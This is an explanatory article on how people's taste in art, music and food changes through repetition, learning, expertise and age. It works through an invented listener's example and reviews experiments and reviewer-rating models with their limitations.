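Suppose that works differ in only one feature, complexity, measured in units of the normal spread of the music Nora knows. Her expectations center on μ, the record is at s, and she expects the music in her future to center on m, with the same spread. Apart from constants, the parts are then

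r = −(s − μ)² / 2

V = −(m − μ)² / 2

The sensory reward r is the logarithm of how probable the record is under her expectations, so it falls as the record gets further from μ. V is the average sensory reward she can expect from future music. Each hearing moves her expectations a fraction α of the way toward the record:

new μ = μ + α(s − μ)

In an invented case, Nora's expectations (μ) start at 0, the record is at 4, and the music she expects to hear later is at 5, perhaps because she has signed up for the jazz course. The parameters are α = 0.2, w_r = 1, w_V = 2 and w₀ = 0. At the first hearing, the sensory reward is −4²/2 = −8. The hearing also moves μ from 0 to 0.8, which raises V from −12.5 to −8.82, a gain of 3.68. The value of the first hearing is −8 + (2 × 3.68) = −0.64.

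| Hearing | μ before the hearing | Sensory reward | Learning reward (2 × ΔV) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −8.00 | 7.36 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −5.12 | 4.97 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1.95 | −2.10 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2.69 | −0.86 | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 3.66 | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 3.94 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With each hearing, the sensory reward rises because the record becomes easier to process, and the learning reward falls because there is less left to learn. In the first few hearings, the sensory reward rises faster than the learning reward falls, so the record's value rises. After the sixth, the sensory reward has almost stopped rising but the learning reward is still falling, so the value falls. It then settles near 0, below its peak but above its value at the first hearing.

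Different numbers change how the record's value moves with repetition. If Nora expects her future music to be at 4, exactly where the record is, the record's value rises with every hearing. If the weight on learning is 3 instead of 2, its value falls from the first hearing onward. The model can therefore fit results that seem to conflict, but a rise, a fall or an inverted U cannot refute it unless researchers measure the person's expectations separately. Brielmann and Dayan fitted a simple version to average beauty ratings from a 2009 experiment by Tinio and Leder, which familiarized people heavily with patterns that varied in symmetry and complexity. A good fit to existing averages is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

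The fall in this example also differs from satiation. Two weeks of silence would have no effect, because μ changes only when Nora hears something. Two weeks of pop would move her expectations back toward simpler music, and she could learn from the record again.

In the model, Nora learns about features, not individual records. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes the same mechanism: the longer a person experiences features, the more probable they become to her. Twenty different records at complexity 4 would therefore produce the same table as twenty plays of one record. Both the rise and the fall in her liking would spread to the whole style, so a generator could make her tire of the style without ever repeating a song.

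### Letter strings and colored grids

Gordon and Holyoak (1983), in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, ran what they believed to be the first experiment on whether liking spreads to new items. They used an artificial grammar, a set of rules that determines which letters can follow which. For example, XXRR was a legal string and XMRX was not. A group of 36 students looked at 16 legal strings five times each, without being told about any rules. They then rated how much they liked 24 new strings, half of them legal, on a scale from 1 to 7. Another group of 46 students memorized the same 16 strings and learned that a rule existed before rating the new ones. A control group of 22 rated the new strings without seeing any others first.

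| Group | Liking for new legal strings | Liking for new illegal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at legal strings | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Memorized legal strings | 4.52 | 4.03 |
| Saw no strings beforehand | 3.54 | 3.67 |

Students who had seen legal strings rated new legal strings 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than illegal ones, while the control group showed no significant preference. They also rated the illegal strings about 0.3 points higher on average than the control group did. Liking seems to have spread partly to strings that followed the rules and partly to letter strings in general. The general rise is less certain because it comes from comparing separate groups, each tested together in one session. The preference for legal strings avoids this problem because the same students rated both kinds.

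The students may have learned fragments of the strings rather than the rules. Gordon and Holyoak cite earlier work suggesting that people first learn which pairs of letters occur, then where in a string those pairs appear. A new string that follows the rules contains many familiar pairs, so liking could spread through shared fragments. This would still matter for art, because a style consists partly of recurring fragments such as chord changes or brushstrokes.

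Their other experiment tested how similar a new item has to be to familiar ones for liking to spread to it. Forty people watched 60 grids of blue and orange squares. Half the people repeatedly saw two standard patterns, and the other half saw only distorted copies in which some squares had switched color. Everyone then rated the standards and new copies with 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the squares switched. Liking declined as the distortion increased. People who had seen only distorted copies liked the standards, which were new to them, as much as people who had seen them many times.

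A slight variation did not please more than the original, although Berlyne's theory predicts that it would in a case like this. Liking also declined more steeply around the standard that people had seen, or seen copies of, 40 times than around the one with 20 presentations, whereas the theory predicts that more repetition should make a variation more attractive. Gordon and Holyoak do not regard this as a complete test, since 40 presentations of a complicated grid may not be enough to make it tedious.

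The spread also appeared only under some conditions. In a preliminary study with only one standard, they found no exposure effect, as Mrkva and Van Boven's theory would predict, because the item had nothing to stand out from. In pilot work, the spread disappeared when people had to rate more than about ten grids.

### Spread to unrelated things

Monahan and colleagues tested whether liking could spread even further. In their second study, 150 students saw five-millisecond flashes of either Chinese characters or random polygons. As before, half saw five items five times each and half saw 25 items once each. Another 55 students saw no flashes. Everyone then rated 15 items on a scale from 1 to 5. For the students who had seen flashes, five items had appeared in the flashes, five were new but of the same kind, and five were of the other kind.

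Repetition raised liking for all three, including the unrelated items. Neither fluency nor salience explains the increase for unrelated items, because a new polygon is no easier to process and has no greater relative exposure. The result fits the wariness explanation, in which the person becomes more relaxed and likes everything a little better. If so, higher ratings for new jazz would not prove that Nora had acquired a taste for jazz, since she might have rated new pop higher too.

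Students still liked new items more when they were of a kind they had already seen. Across the repeated and single-exposure groups, average liking was 3.03 for old items, 2.94 for new items of the same kind and 2.56 for unrelated ones. Old items had no significant advantage over new ones of the same kind. Each kind was the familiar one for about half of the students, so the gap of 0.38 between similar and unrelated items is unlikely to be because one kind was more appealing. Students who saw 25 items once each, as they would with a generator that never repeats itself, also liked new items of the same kind more than unrelated ones.

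All of this depends on effects from flashes that people could not identify, and other researchers have had trouble producing them. Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, ran three experiments and did not find the effect for items people failed to recognize. Mrkva and Van Boven cite four other studies suggesting the effect is smaller or absent when people are unaware of the exposure.

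### Melodies in an unfamiliar scale

Music is harder to study because adults have spent years absorbing the patterns of their own culture. Some researchers avoid this problem by using the Bohlen–Pierce scale, which no established musical culture uses. Most scales repeat when the frequency of a note doubles, but this one repeats when it triples, and it divides that span into 13 equal steps. In 2010, Loui and colleagues reported that repeated exposure to melodies in this scale could change how much people liked those same melodies.

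Kathios, Sachs and colleagues (2023), in *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward*, extended this work in nine studies with 1,185 people. In a typical study, participants heard 20-second melodies between 2 and 16 times each over about 22 minutes, while listening for a wobbling note that kept them attentive. They then rated, from 1 to 6, those melodies, some new ones, and altered copies whose endings broke the melodies' harmonic rules.

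Liking rose only slightly with repetition. In the first four studies, which included 667 people in total, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of hearings went with an increase of 0.04 standard deviations in liking and 0.33 in how familiar the melodies seemed. Repetition and the type of ending together accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in liking. A study of 156 people in China found a similar pattern.

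People also preferred the original endings to the altered ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. They could have learned the rules of the style, in which case the preference should extend to new melodies, or they could have remembered how each melody ended. To test which explanation was right, Kathios and colleagues played the rule-breaking versions to 163 people during the exposure phase of another study. These listeners preferred the rule-breaking endings they had heard to correct endings they hadn't heard. Kathios and colleagues conclude that liking depends more on memory for particular melodies than on learned rules.

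That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The preference for endings people had heard was 0.11 standard deviations when those endings followed the rules and 0.05 when they broke them. We would expect such a drop if liking depended partly on the rules. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), so style may still have some influence. Ratings of entirely new melodies with correct and incorrect endings would test this more directly. Participants did rate some, but the studies were too small to analyze those ratings alone.

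Twenty-two minutes may also be too short to learn a style. In *Tracking the emergence of a pitch hierarchy using an artificial grammar requires extended exposure*, Sauvé, Satkunarajah and Zendel conclude that listeners need extended exposure to develop a sense of which notes in a new system are more central than others. So a change in liking that spreads only weakly to a style after one session might still spread more strongly after months of listening.

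### Which explanations predict spread

The explanations disagree most clearly about works that a person has never met.

| Explanation | New works in the same style | Unrelated new works |
|---|---|---|
| Less wariness | Liking rises | Liking rises, if the relief affects mood in general |
| Fluency | Liking rises where the works share structure | No change |
| Learning and tedium | Liking rises, then falls as the style becomes tedious | No change |
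| Salience | Liking rises only if the style as a whole stands out | No change |
| Mental rehearsal | No change, unless people rehearse what the works share | No change |
| Brielmann and Dayan's model | Liking can rise and then fall, as for a repeated work | Change only through shared features |

No single explanation in the table fits all the results, so more than one process is probably at work. The preference for new legal strings supports fluency and Brielmann and Dayan's model, while the rise in liking for unrelated shapes supports reduced wariness. The results for Bohlen–Pierce melodies suggest that much of the change is limited to the particular works people have heard.

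There is fairly good evidence that liking can spread to similar new items when the items are letter strings or simple visual patterns, since different laboratories have found the effect with different materials. The evidence for music is weak. None of these experiments used paintings, stories or songs in a style that people already knew, and all of them measured liking during or immediately after a single session. They therefore support a small and possibly brief rise in liking for new works that closely resemble familiar ones. Some models of recommender systems are built on the stronger assumption that a person's taste moves steadily toward whatever the system shows.

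## How learning and expertise change what a person likes

Most experiments on repetition use things that people have no opinion about yet. An acquired taste starts from dislike, and repetition is only one of several things that can turn dislike into liking. The evidence is clearest for food, because researchers can control what people taste, how often they taste it and what comes with it.

### Repeated tasting

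The psychologist Patricia Pliner tested the mere exposure effect on drinks in *The Effects of Mere Exposure on Liking for Edible Substances* (1982). College students tasted some unfamiliar tropical juices 20 times, others 10 or 5 times, and some not at all, then rated them all. The more often they had tasted a juice, the higher they rated it, according to the Sun Journal newspaper. The students didn't necessarily dislike the juices to begin with, so although the experiment shows that repeated tasting can create a liking, it doesn't show that it can reverse a dislike.

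*Effects of Exposure and Context on Hedonics of Olfactory-Taste Mixtures* (Murphy, 1982) tested less appealing drinks, made of water with salt, a lemon-scented chemical called citral, or both. Twelve people rated all the drinks twice within an hour and twice more about two weeks later. Their ratings became more negative within the hour, but after the two-week gap they found the drinks less unpleasant than before. This resembles Nora's experience with the jazz record, where satiation hid the benefit of familiarity until she took a break. When ten of the people came back a year later, their ratings had returned to where they began. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that a dislike that has weakened with tasting can return once the tasting stops.

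Children have more new foods to get used to. The encyclopedia entry *Acceptance and Rejection* explains that infants can safely accept almost anything and adults choose their food, but older children may come across things that are unsafe to eat. According to *Practice does make perfect* (2008), earlier research had found that 10 to 15 tastings can increase how much people like and eat a new food. The study followed a small clinical group of children, who needed fewer tastings of each new food as their diets grew. They may have learned a general lesson, such as that new foods are usually harmless. However, the study counted the tastings needed before a child would eat a food, and children can eat things they don't like.

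Aprifel's *Healthy Eating in Childhood* describes a pilot study in which two-year-olds who tasted the same vegetable every day for two weeks came to like it more and ate more of it. Their mothers had learned the method in group sessions, so the children may also have responded to their mothers' attention, and the article calls for a randomized trial.

### Sugar, company and harmless danger

People often taste a food repeatedly alongside something they already like, so either the repetition or the pairing could increase their liking for it. To separate these causes, Zellner, Rozin and colleagues (1983), in *Conditioned Enhancement of Humans' Liking for Flavor by Pairing with Sweetness*, gave people 24 small samples of one flavor with sugar and 24 of another without. Exposure alone should have affected both flavors about equally. In all three studies, liking for the sweetened flavor rose relative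 to the other, and the difference remained a week later, which suggests that pairing had an effect beyond that of exposure. In two of the three studies, people also came to like the unsweetened flavor more than they had at the start, as the mere exposure effect predicts.

A benefit that accompanies a flavor does not always make people like the flavor more. In *Role of specific postingestional effects and medicinal context*, Pliner, Rozin and colleagues studied people who repeatedly took a distinctive-tasting drug that made them feel better. Their liking for the taste did not increase overall, and no type of benefit was associated with an increase. Sweetness may increase liking when the drugs did not because it arrives with the flavor, while a drug takes time to work. But people may also resist enjoying something they think of as medicine.

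Other people's behavior may also change what a person likes. *Providing Information about a Flavor to Preschoolers* distinguishes modeling, in which a child watches adults, other children or admired figures eat a food, from exposure, reward, pairing and teaching. These overlap in practice. A child who copies an older sister, for example, also tastes the food. To isolate the sister's influence, researchers would need to compare the child with others who tasted the food equally often without watching anyone eat it.

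A liking for chili pepper is harder to explain because chili hurts. In 1980, Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller used interviews, questionnaires and taste measurements to study how people in Mexico and the United States come to like it. Eating food with gradually increasing amounts of chili seemed to be enough. They found that regular eaters lost very little sensitivity to the burn, so people who liked chili were enjoying much the same sensation that others avoided.

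Rozin and Schiller suggested several reasons for this reversal. Chili improves bland food, and families eat it together, so pairing and social example could both contribute. They also proposed that people enjoy the burn because it feels dangerous but they know it is harmless, and compared eating chili to riding a roller coaster. In this last explanation, the initial dislike helps make the later enjoyment possible, whereas in the others it is only an obstacle. Someone who can no longer feel the burn should lose interest in chili if the appeal was the harmless danger, but should still enjoy its flavor if the appeal came from years of good meals. Rozin and Schiller did not assign people to eat chili under different conditions, so their study could not establish how much each cause contributes.

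### A lottery for museum visits

Experiments on art rarely separate the causes this well, but one large study used a lottery to decide which students would get an introduction to art first. The Crystal Bridges Museum of American Art opened in Bentonville, Arkansas, in 2011, in an area where few children had ever been to an art museum. It offered free school tours, and 525 groups with 38,347 students applied in the first two semesters. For *Creating Cultural Consumers* (2014), Kisida, Greene and Bowen worked with the museum to match similar groups in pairs and randomly choose which group in each pair would go first. The other group went a semester later.

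The tours took about half a day. Students watched a five-minute video at school beforehand, then discussed four or five works at the museum in groups of 10 to 15 with a trained guide. About three weeks later, researchers surveyed both groups in their classrooms. The study included 10,912 students at 123 schools, and the main analysis covers the 8,239 in grades 3 to 12.

Students who had taken the tour were 0.09 standard deviations more interested in visiting art museums, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The effect was larger for students with less previous access to the arts. It was 0.14 standard deviations for those who had never taken dance, music, art or drama lessons outside school, and an estimated 0.23 at schools where 90% of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Some students answered the survey as late as eight weeks after the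 tour, and the effect showed no sign of fading by then.

Kisida and colleagues also gave 5,791 students coupons for a free family visit, valid for up to five months. Students who had taken the tour received 49% of the coupons, but they and their families made up 58% of the 658 people who used them. That is about 44% more visitors per coupon than in the other group. Visits were still rare, with roughly six child visitors per 100 students who had taken the tour and four per 100 who had not.

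The coupons are better evidence than survey answers, but students in the comparison group knew their own school tour was coming, which gave them less reason to make a separate trip. The statistical test also treated every visitor as an independent case, although families came together, so the test overstates how certain the difference is.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the students who took the tour were already keener on museums. But the study does not show that they came to like art more. Their general interest in art, measured by items such as "Art is interesting to me", rose by only 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations, which was at best marginally significant. Nobody asked how much they liked particular works, so the study cannot show a change in taste as a set of weights. It also can't separate the effect of the paintings from that of the building or the discussion. Kisida and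 colleagues cite an experiment in which an arts program for teenagers in Dutch schools had no significant effect on cultural participation or attitudes, so the Arkansas result may not apply to every kind of arts education.

### Reviewers who gain experience

Researchers can't randomly assign people to spend ten years studying beer, so they rely on review sites, which record people's ratings of products over many years. But people who stay in a hobby may differ from those who leave, and this difference can be mistaken for a change in taste. Suppose 100 beginners try strong ale, and half give it four stars and half give it two. If the half who dislike it leave the site and nobody changes their mind, the average rating still rises from three stars among beginners to four among veterans, which makes strong ale look like an acquired taste.

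McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, built a model of how individual reviewers change, using 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and movies. They started from a standard formula for recommending products:

predicted rating = α + β(reviewer) + β(product) + γ(reviewer) · γ(product)

Here α is a baseline, β(reviewer) is how generous the reviewer is, and β(product) is how highly people generally rate the product. The last term is a dot product of weights and features, like w · x, but with features learned from the ratings. McAuley and Leskovec then gave every number in the formula five versions, one for each stage of experience. Because a product's features can differ between stages, the model can represent a reviewer who perceives a beer differently as well as one who wants different things from it, but its results don't show which change occurred.

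Each reviewer's stage isn't known in advance, so the computer starts with a provisional assignment of ratings to stages. It fits the five versions of the formula to that assignment, with a penalty for abrupt differences between neighboring stages. It then keeps the formulas fixed and finds the sequence of stages that best predicts each reviewer's ratings. A reviewer can stay in a stage or move up, but never down. The computer repeats the fitting and the reassignment until no rating changes stage.

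In an invented two-stage example of the second step, beginners are expected to give lager 3.2 stars and strong ale 3.6, while experts are expected to give them 2.7 and 4.1.

| Review, in order | Actual rating | Squared error as a beginner | Squared error as an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lager | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Strong ale | 3.5 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Another lager | 2.6 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Another strong ale | 4.2 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

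Treating the reviewer as either a beginner or an expert throughout gives a total error of 0.74. Moving the reviewer from beginner to expert after the second review reduces the total to 0.04, so the computer puts the change there. If the reviewer then gave a fifth beer, another lager, 3.1 stars, the beginner formula would fit better, but the reviewer would stay in the expert stage because the rules don't allow moving down.

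McAuley and Leskovec tested the model on ratings they had held back, comparing it with the standard formula and with a version in which the whole community moves through the stages together. The results below are for each reviewer's most recent ratings, on a scale up to 5.

| Ratings | Mean squared error, standard formula | Community stages | Personal stages | Reduction from standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
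| BeerAdvocate | 0.452 | 0.427 | 0.400 | 11.6% |
| RateBeer | 0.496 | 0.458 | 0.406 | 18.3% |
| Amazon fine foods | 1.582 | 1.529 | 1.475 | 6.8% |
| Amazon movies | 1.379 | 1.371 | 1.051 | 23.8% |
| CellarTracker (wine) | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 18.5% |

Personal stages gave the best predictions in every case. Even the largest improvement, for movies, was modest when measured in stars. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) fell from about 1.17 to 1.03.

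When McAuley and Leskovec divided each reviewer's history into equal periods, the predictions were slightly worse than when they divided the site's history the same way. The large gains came from using a computer to estimate when each person moved up a stage. But this method can also place some reviewers in the top stage from their first review and keep others in the bottom stage throughout, so the stages may partly sort people into types instead of tracking how they change. A model that assigned each reviewer permanently to one of five groups would have been a useful comparison. If it had predicted just as well, the improvement would not have been evidence of change within a person.

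McAuley and Leskovec compared reviewers who stayed with those who left, meaning those who went six months without writing a review. They looked at the first 10 ratings of everyone who had written at least 10, and the first 100 of everyone who had written at least 100. Those who later left began at about the same stage as those who stayed but progressed more slowly. This makes it less likely that the two groups differed in experience from the start, but it confirms that they developed differently. The ratings in the top stage therefore come disproportionately from people whose taste was moving in that direction anyway. The data can't show what those who left would have come to like if they had stayed.

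### More extreme or more moderate

On RateBeer, the general ratings of products differed by up to half a star between the lowest and highest stages. Beginners rated almost all lagers higher than experts did, and experts rated almost all strong ales higher, so McAuley and Leskovec call strong ales an acquired taste. However, they found essentially no products that beginners disliked and experts liked. Both groups preferred strong ales to lagers, but the experts' preference was stronger. Experts generally rated well-rated products higher than beginners did and poorly rated ones lower, though not on the wine site. The model therefore provides little evidence that people come to like what they once disliked. Some individuals could still have done so, since these comparisons use group averages.

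Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reviewing Experts' Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers*, found nearly the opposite for hotels and restaurants. Reviewers with expert status gave fewer extreme ratings than novices, rating excellent businesses lower and mediocre ones higher. The same people had given more extreme ratings before they became experts, so differences between reviewers do not fully explain the result.

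Nguyen and colleagues explain that experienced reviewers consider more aspects of a visit, and few places are superb or terrible in every respect. Suppose each aspect of a hotel has a 60% chance of deserving five stars, independently of the others. A guest who considers only the room will give five stars 60% of the time. A guest who requires the room, service and location all to deserve five stars will give them about 22% of the time. The second guest may enjoy hotels just as much, so a change in ratings can reflect a new way of judging. This is a problem for any system that treats ratings as a direct record of liking.

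The two studies also define expertise differently. McAuley and Leskovec infer it from patterns in the ratings, while Nguyen and colleagues use the status that review sites award for writing many good reviews. Someone can write excellent hotel reviews without having developed a particular taste in hotels. For beer and movies, McAuley and Leskovec's study seems closer to what people usually mean by an acquired taste, but Nguyen and colleagues' study offers a clearer comparison within the same person.

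Progress may not be smooth either. In three of McAuley and Leskovec's five collections, reviewers were hardest to predict in the fourth stage, just below the top. According to Northeastern University, a later study by the marketing researcher Matthew Rocklage followed the language of people reviewing wine, beer and cosmetics. As they gained experience, they first lost confidence and used more words such as "maybe", then regained it. A period in which people realize how much they don't know could explain both results, although nobody has shown that the loss of confidence and the unpredictability happen at the same point.

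### Expertise and emotion

*Emotionally Numb* (Rocklage, Rucker and colleagues, 2021) found that expertise went with weaker emotion, even though people often study what they love in the hope of enjoying it more. The study used 6 million observations from more than 700,000 consumers. Kellogg Insight's *Expertise Can Be a Buzzkill* (2021) explains that a program scored the emotional strength of words from 0 to 9, with "loved" at 8.26 and "enjoyable" at 6.58. On the film site Rotten Tomatoes, professional critics scored 0.126 points lower than ordinary viewers. That is a small difference, about as much as if critics wrote "enjoyable" instead of "loved" one time in 13.

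Critics differ from other viewers in more than expertise. For example, they write for a living. Rocklage and colleagues therefore followed individual wine and beer reviewers over time. The more drinks a person reviewed, the less emotional their notes became, whether or not they liked the drink. Comparing reviewers with their own earlier reviews controls for stable differences between people who keep reviewing and people who stop. But it cannot show how those who stopped would have changed, and regular reviewers may learn to write less emotionally without feeling any less.

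Rocklage and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running an experiment. They asked 601 people to describe six photographs by choosing adjectives from a list, gave them a short course on either photography or wine, and then had them describe six more photographs. People who took the photography course and said they had applied it chose words about 0.1 points less emotional than before. The emotionality of the words chosen stayed almost the same for people who took the wine course and for those who took the photography course but said they had not applied it.

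The researchers assigned people to courses at random, but couldn't randomize who applied what they learned. Those who applied it may have been more analytical to begin with, or more willing to do what they thought the researchers wanted. The evidence would be stronger if the photography group as a whole had shown an average decline, regardless of who said they used the course. The course also taught people to talk about composition and color, which could have changed the adjectives they chose without changing their feelings.

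Another experiment suggests that the dulling is not permanent. Among 196 people who described photographs, those who considered themselves more expert used less emotional words, but this gap disappeared in a group that Rocklage and colleagues told to focus on their feelings. Knowledge seems to reduce emotion mainly when people use it to analyze a work. If so, the change depends on how a person approaches a work at the time and doesn't require a lasting change in taste. Weaker emotion also doesn't have to mean lower liking. Smith's participants found repeated paintings less moving but liked them just as much, and a wine expert may similarly give a bottle top marks without being thrilled by it.

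### Fixed taste and growing skill

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker propose that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone. In their view, a person who comes to love music has the same tastes as before but has become better at enjoying music. Stigler and Becker call the accumulated skill and experience "consumption capital."

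In their model, people do not get satisfaction directly from a record. They use time and skill to produce "music appreciation", and it is the appreciation that satisfies them. Leaving out some details, the model has three parts:

U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

S = h(earlier M, E)

U is a person's satisfaction, M is music appreciation and Z is everything else the person consumes. t is the time spent on music, and S is music capital, which grows with earlier appreciation and depends on education, E. With more capital, a person gets more appreciation from each hour of listening. Stigler and Becker call tastes constant because the function that determines U from M and Z never changes.

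Appreciation also has a shadow price, which is a cost that isn't set by a market. It is the value of the time needed to produce one more unit of appreciation, minus the value of the future time that the practice will save. Suppose an hour of Nora's time is worth $20. Before her jazz course, she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of jazz, so a unit costs $20 in time. If the practice also saves her $5 worth of time later, the shadow price is $15. After the course, she gets three units an hour, so each costs about $6.67 in time, and she chooses more jazz because the price has fallen.

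This explains why someone might persist with music that gives little pleasure at first. ArtsJournal's *Book diary* (2022) applies a later theory by Becker and Kevin Murphy to opera. A person may start going even if they don't enjoy it much, because they expect the early evenings to make later ones more rewarding. On this view, Nora's first weeks with the jazz record could have been an investment, if she foresaw the result.

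The theory also predicts that Nora may spend either more or less time on jazz as her skill grows. Suppose she comes to need only a third as much listening time for each unit of appreciation. She will then want more appreciation, but her total listening time depends on how much more. If she wants nine times as much, she will listen for three times as long. If she wants only 1.7 times as much, she will spend about 40% less time listening than before, even though she gets more from it. Listening time alone is therefore a poor measure of how much skill she has gained.

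### How to tell skill from taste

The Mises Institute, which promotes a rival school of economics, objects that Stigler and Becker rule out changes in taste by definition. Someone who switches from preferring chocolate ice cream to preferring vanilla has changed taste in the ordinary sense, and calling the change consumption capital does not explain it. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much behavior it helps explain. Their approach is more convincing for jazz, where there is clearly something to learn, than for ice cream.

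Nora's choices alone can't show whether her skill or her taste weight has increased, because either could raise her liking for a record by the same amount. Researchers would also need to measure her skill in a way that doesn't depend on liking. They could regularly test whether she can follow a chord sequence or recognize a tune inside a solo, and ask how much she likes jazz records she hasn't heard before. If her taste is fixed, her liking should rise only as her skill does. If her liking kept rising long after her test scores had leveled off, or fell permanently while her scores stayed high, that would be evidence that her taste had changed.

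The experiment by Zellner and colleagues comes close to such a test. People tasted both flavors 24 times, so they had equal practice with each, but they came to prefer the one that had come with sugar. It is hard to see what extra skill the sugar could have given them. A defender of Stigler and Becker could reply that pleasant associations are also a form of capital, but then almost any change in liking would count as capital, and no observation could refute the theory. The results on emotion also fit the theory poorly. If expertise makes each hour of wine tasting more productive, one might expect experts to feel more emotion. They could be gaining some other kind of satisfaction, but researchers would have to measure it separately before it could support the theory.

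Researchers could also test whether lack of skill keeps beginners from enjoying jazz, without waiting years for them to learn. They could randomly give some beginners a guide that points out the structure of a solo as it plays. If those beginners enjoyed the solo as much as experienced listeners do, lack of skill had been the obstacle. If they could follow every phrase and still preferred pop, the difference would lie in what they want from music. A system that generates music could help an unskilled listener by making a theme easier to follow, but this would do little for someone who already follows the theme and doesn't like it.

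## How taste changes with age

The philosopher David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that a reader may favor the love poet Ovid at twenty, the more reflective Horace at forty and perhaps the historian Tacitus at fifty. He thought this was because young people have warmer passions, older people enjoy reflecting on how to live, and people choose a favorite author as they choose a friend, for having a similar temperament. His essay was about whether some critics judge art better than others, but he considered these differences natural and not worth arguing about.

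If Hume is right, each generation passes through roughly the same sequence and leaves its early favorites behind. Much of the research on music starts instead from the idea that people acquire their taste when young and keep it. Both can be true of one person. Nora might grow fonder of classical music as she ages and still prefer the pop of her youth to any other pop.

### Songs from a listener's youth

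Holbrook and Schindler (1989), in *Some Exploratory Findings on the Development of Musical Tastes*, asked 108 people to rate 28 popular songs released between 1932 and 1986. They then calculated each listener's age when each song came out, known as the song-specific age:

song-specific age = year of the song − listener's year of birth

Song-specific age is a listener's age when a song was a hit. For a 1985 hit, it is 20 for someone born in 1965 and −5 for someone born in 1990. Average liking rose with song-specific age to a peak at about 23.5 years, then fell. One explanation Holbrook and Schindler offered is a period of heightened sensitivity, like the critical periods in which some young animals form lasting attachments.

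The curve had a correlation of 0.84 with averaged ratings but only 0.46 with individual ones. Squared, these correlations mean that it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the averages and 21% in individual ratings. Averaging hides most of the disagreement about a song among people of the same age.

Later researchers also found a peak, but at other ages. Hemming repeated the study in Germany with a larger sample in 2013, and accounts of the result conflict. FORRT's *Some Exploratory Findings on the Development of Musical Tastes*, an entry on the original paper in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed because the peak recurred, but at 17.36 years. Another account gives 8.59 years and reports that Hemming found no support for the original claim. The two figures may come from different analyses of the same ratings.

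The original researchers replied that Hemming should have removed outliers at the extreme ages, where there were few ratings. They also objected that a cutoff of 50 ratings was arbitrary and had discarded much of the data. They added that a lopsided distribution needed a more flexible curve than a quadratic. Reanalyzing the data with these changes moved the peak to 19.23 years.

In an American replication published in 2022, the estimated peak age depended on the choice of curve. In the study, 1,036 adults aged 18 to 84 rated 30-second excerpts of 34 hits from 1950 to 2016. A quadratic curve put the peak at age 10, while a cubic, which can rise and fall at different rates, put it at 17.6. The researchers preferred the two-lines test, which fits one straight line to the lower ages and another to the higher ones. The pattern counts as an inverted U only if the first line clearly rises and the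 second clearly falls. This avoids the false downturn that a quadratic can produce, as in the research on repetition. Both conditions held, and the lines met at 16.8 years.

After that age, liking fell by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, so a hit from when someone was 40 would score nearly half a standard deviation below one from their late teens. Only 13% of participants individually showed both a significant rise and a significant fall, though 34 ratings per person are few for such a test. The peak age also varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of more than 20 years.

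### Good years for songs

The most skeptical replication is *Farewell to Holbrook & Schindler's (1989) "Song-Specific Age"?* (Kopiez, Weigang and colleagues, 2021). Its 162 participants, with an average age of 59, each rated 18 excerpts chosen at random from 87 German hits released between 1930 and 2017. Ratings peaked for songs released when participants were 14.16 years old, but the curve explained only 18% of the variation in the averaged ratings. Among participants aged 50 and over, the peak was at 22.63 years, close to the original study's figure, but the fit was still weak.

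Kopiez and colleagues also found four patterns in the ratings of individual songs: constantly high, constantly low, rising over time and falling over time. They argue that different mixtures of these patterns could produce different peaks without any special influence from a listener's youth.

Ratings could peak for music from people's mid-teens even if their age when it came out had no effect on their taste. Suppose everyone, young or old, likes the hits of 1975 best. Ratings would then peak for songs released when listeners were 25 if they were born in 1950, 15 if born in 1960, and 5 if born in 1970. A study whose participants were mostly born around 1960 would therefore seem to show that people prefer the music of their mid-teens.

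Comparing people born in different years can help distinguish an effect of youth from a shared preference for the songs of one period. If youth matters, the peak should stay at the same song-specific age in every group, whereas a shared preference should make it come later for older people. The peak did come later among Kopiez and colleagues' older participants, which fits a shared preference, and in the American replication individual peaks did not cluster around one age across birth years. Neither result is precise enough to rule out an influence of youth, but together they make the original figure of 23.5 a poor basis for predicting which songs a particular person will like.

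### Memory, meaning and liking

People also tend to remember more from between about ages 10 and 30 than from other periods of life, which psychologists call the reminiscence bump. A song can bring back memories or matter to someone without being one they especially enjoy, so the reminiscence bump is weak evidence that people especially like songs from those years.

A study led by Iballa Burunat asked people in 84 countries to name a piece of music with deep personal meaning. According to the University of Jyväskylä's *Global study shows why the songs from our teens leave a lasting mark on us* (2025), the pieces most often dated from when the person was around 17, with a peak at about 16 for men and after 19 for women. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Teenage Songs Define Us*, the study had 1,891 participants, and women increasingly chose recent music as they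 got older.

Participants chose one important piece rather than rating a range of songs. A simple count of their choices would also favor songs from their youth, because a 25-year-old can choose a song from when they were 17 but not from when they will be 50. The results for older participants are therefore more informative. Older men still favored music from their youth, but many older women felt closest to recent songs, which does not fit the idea that everyone's taste is set in adolescence.

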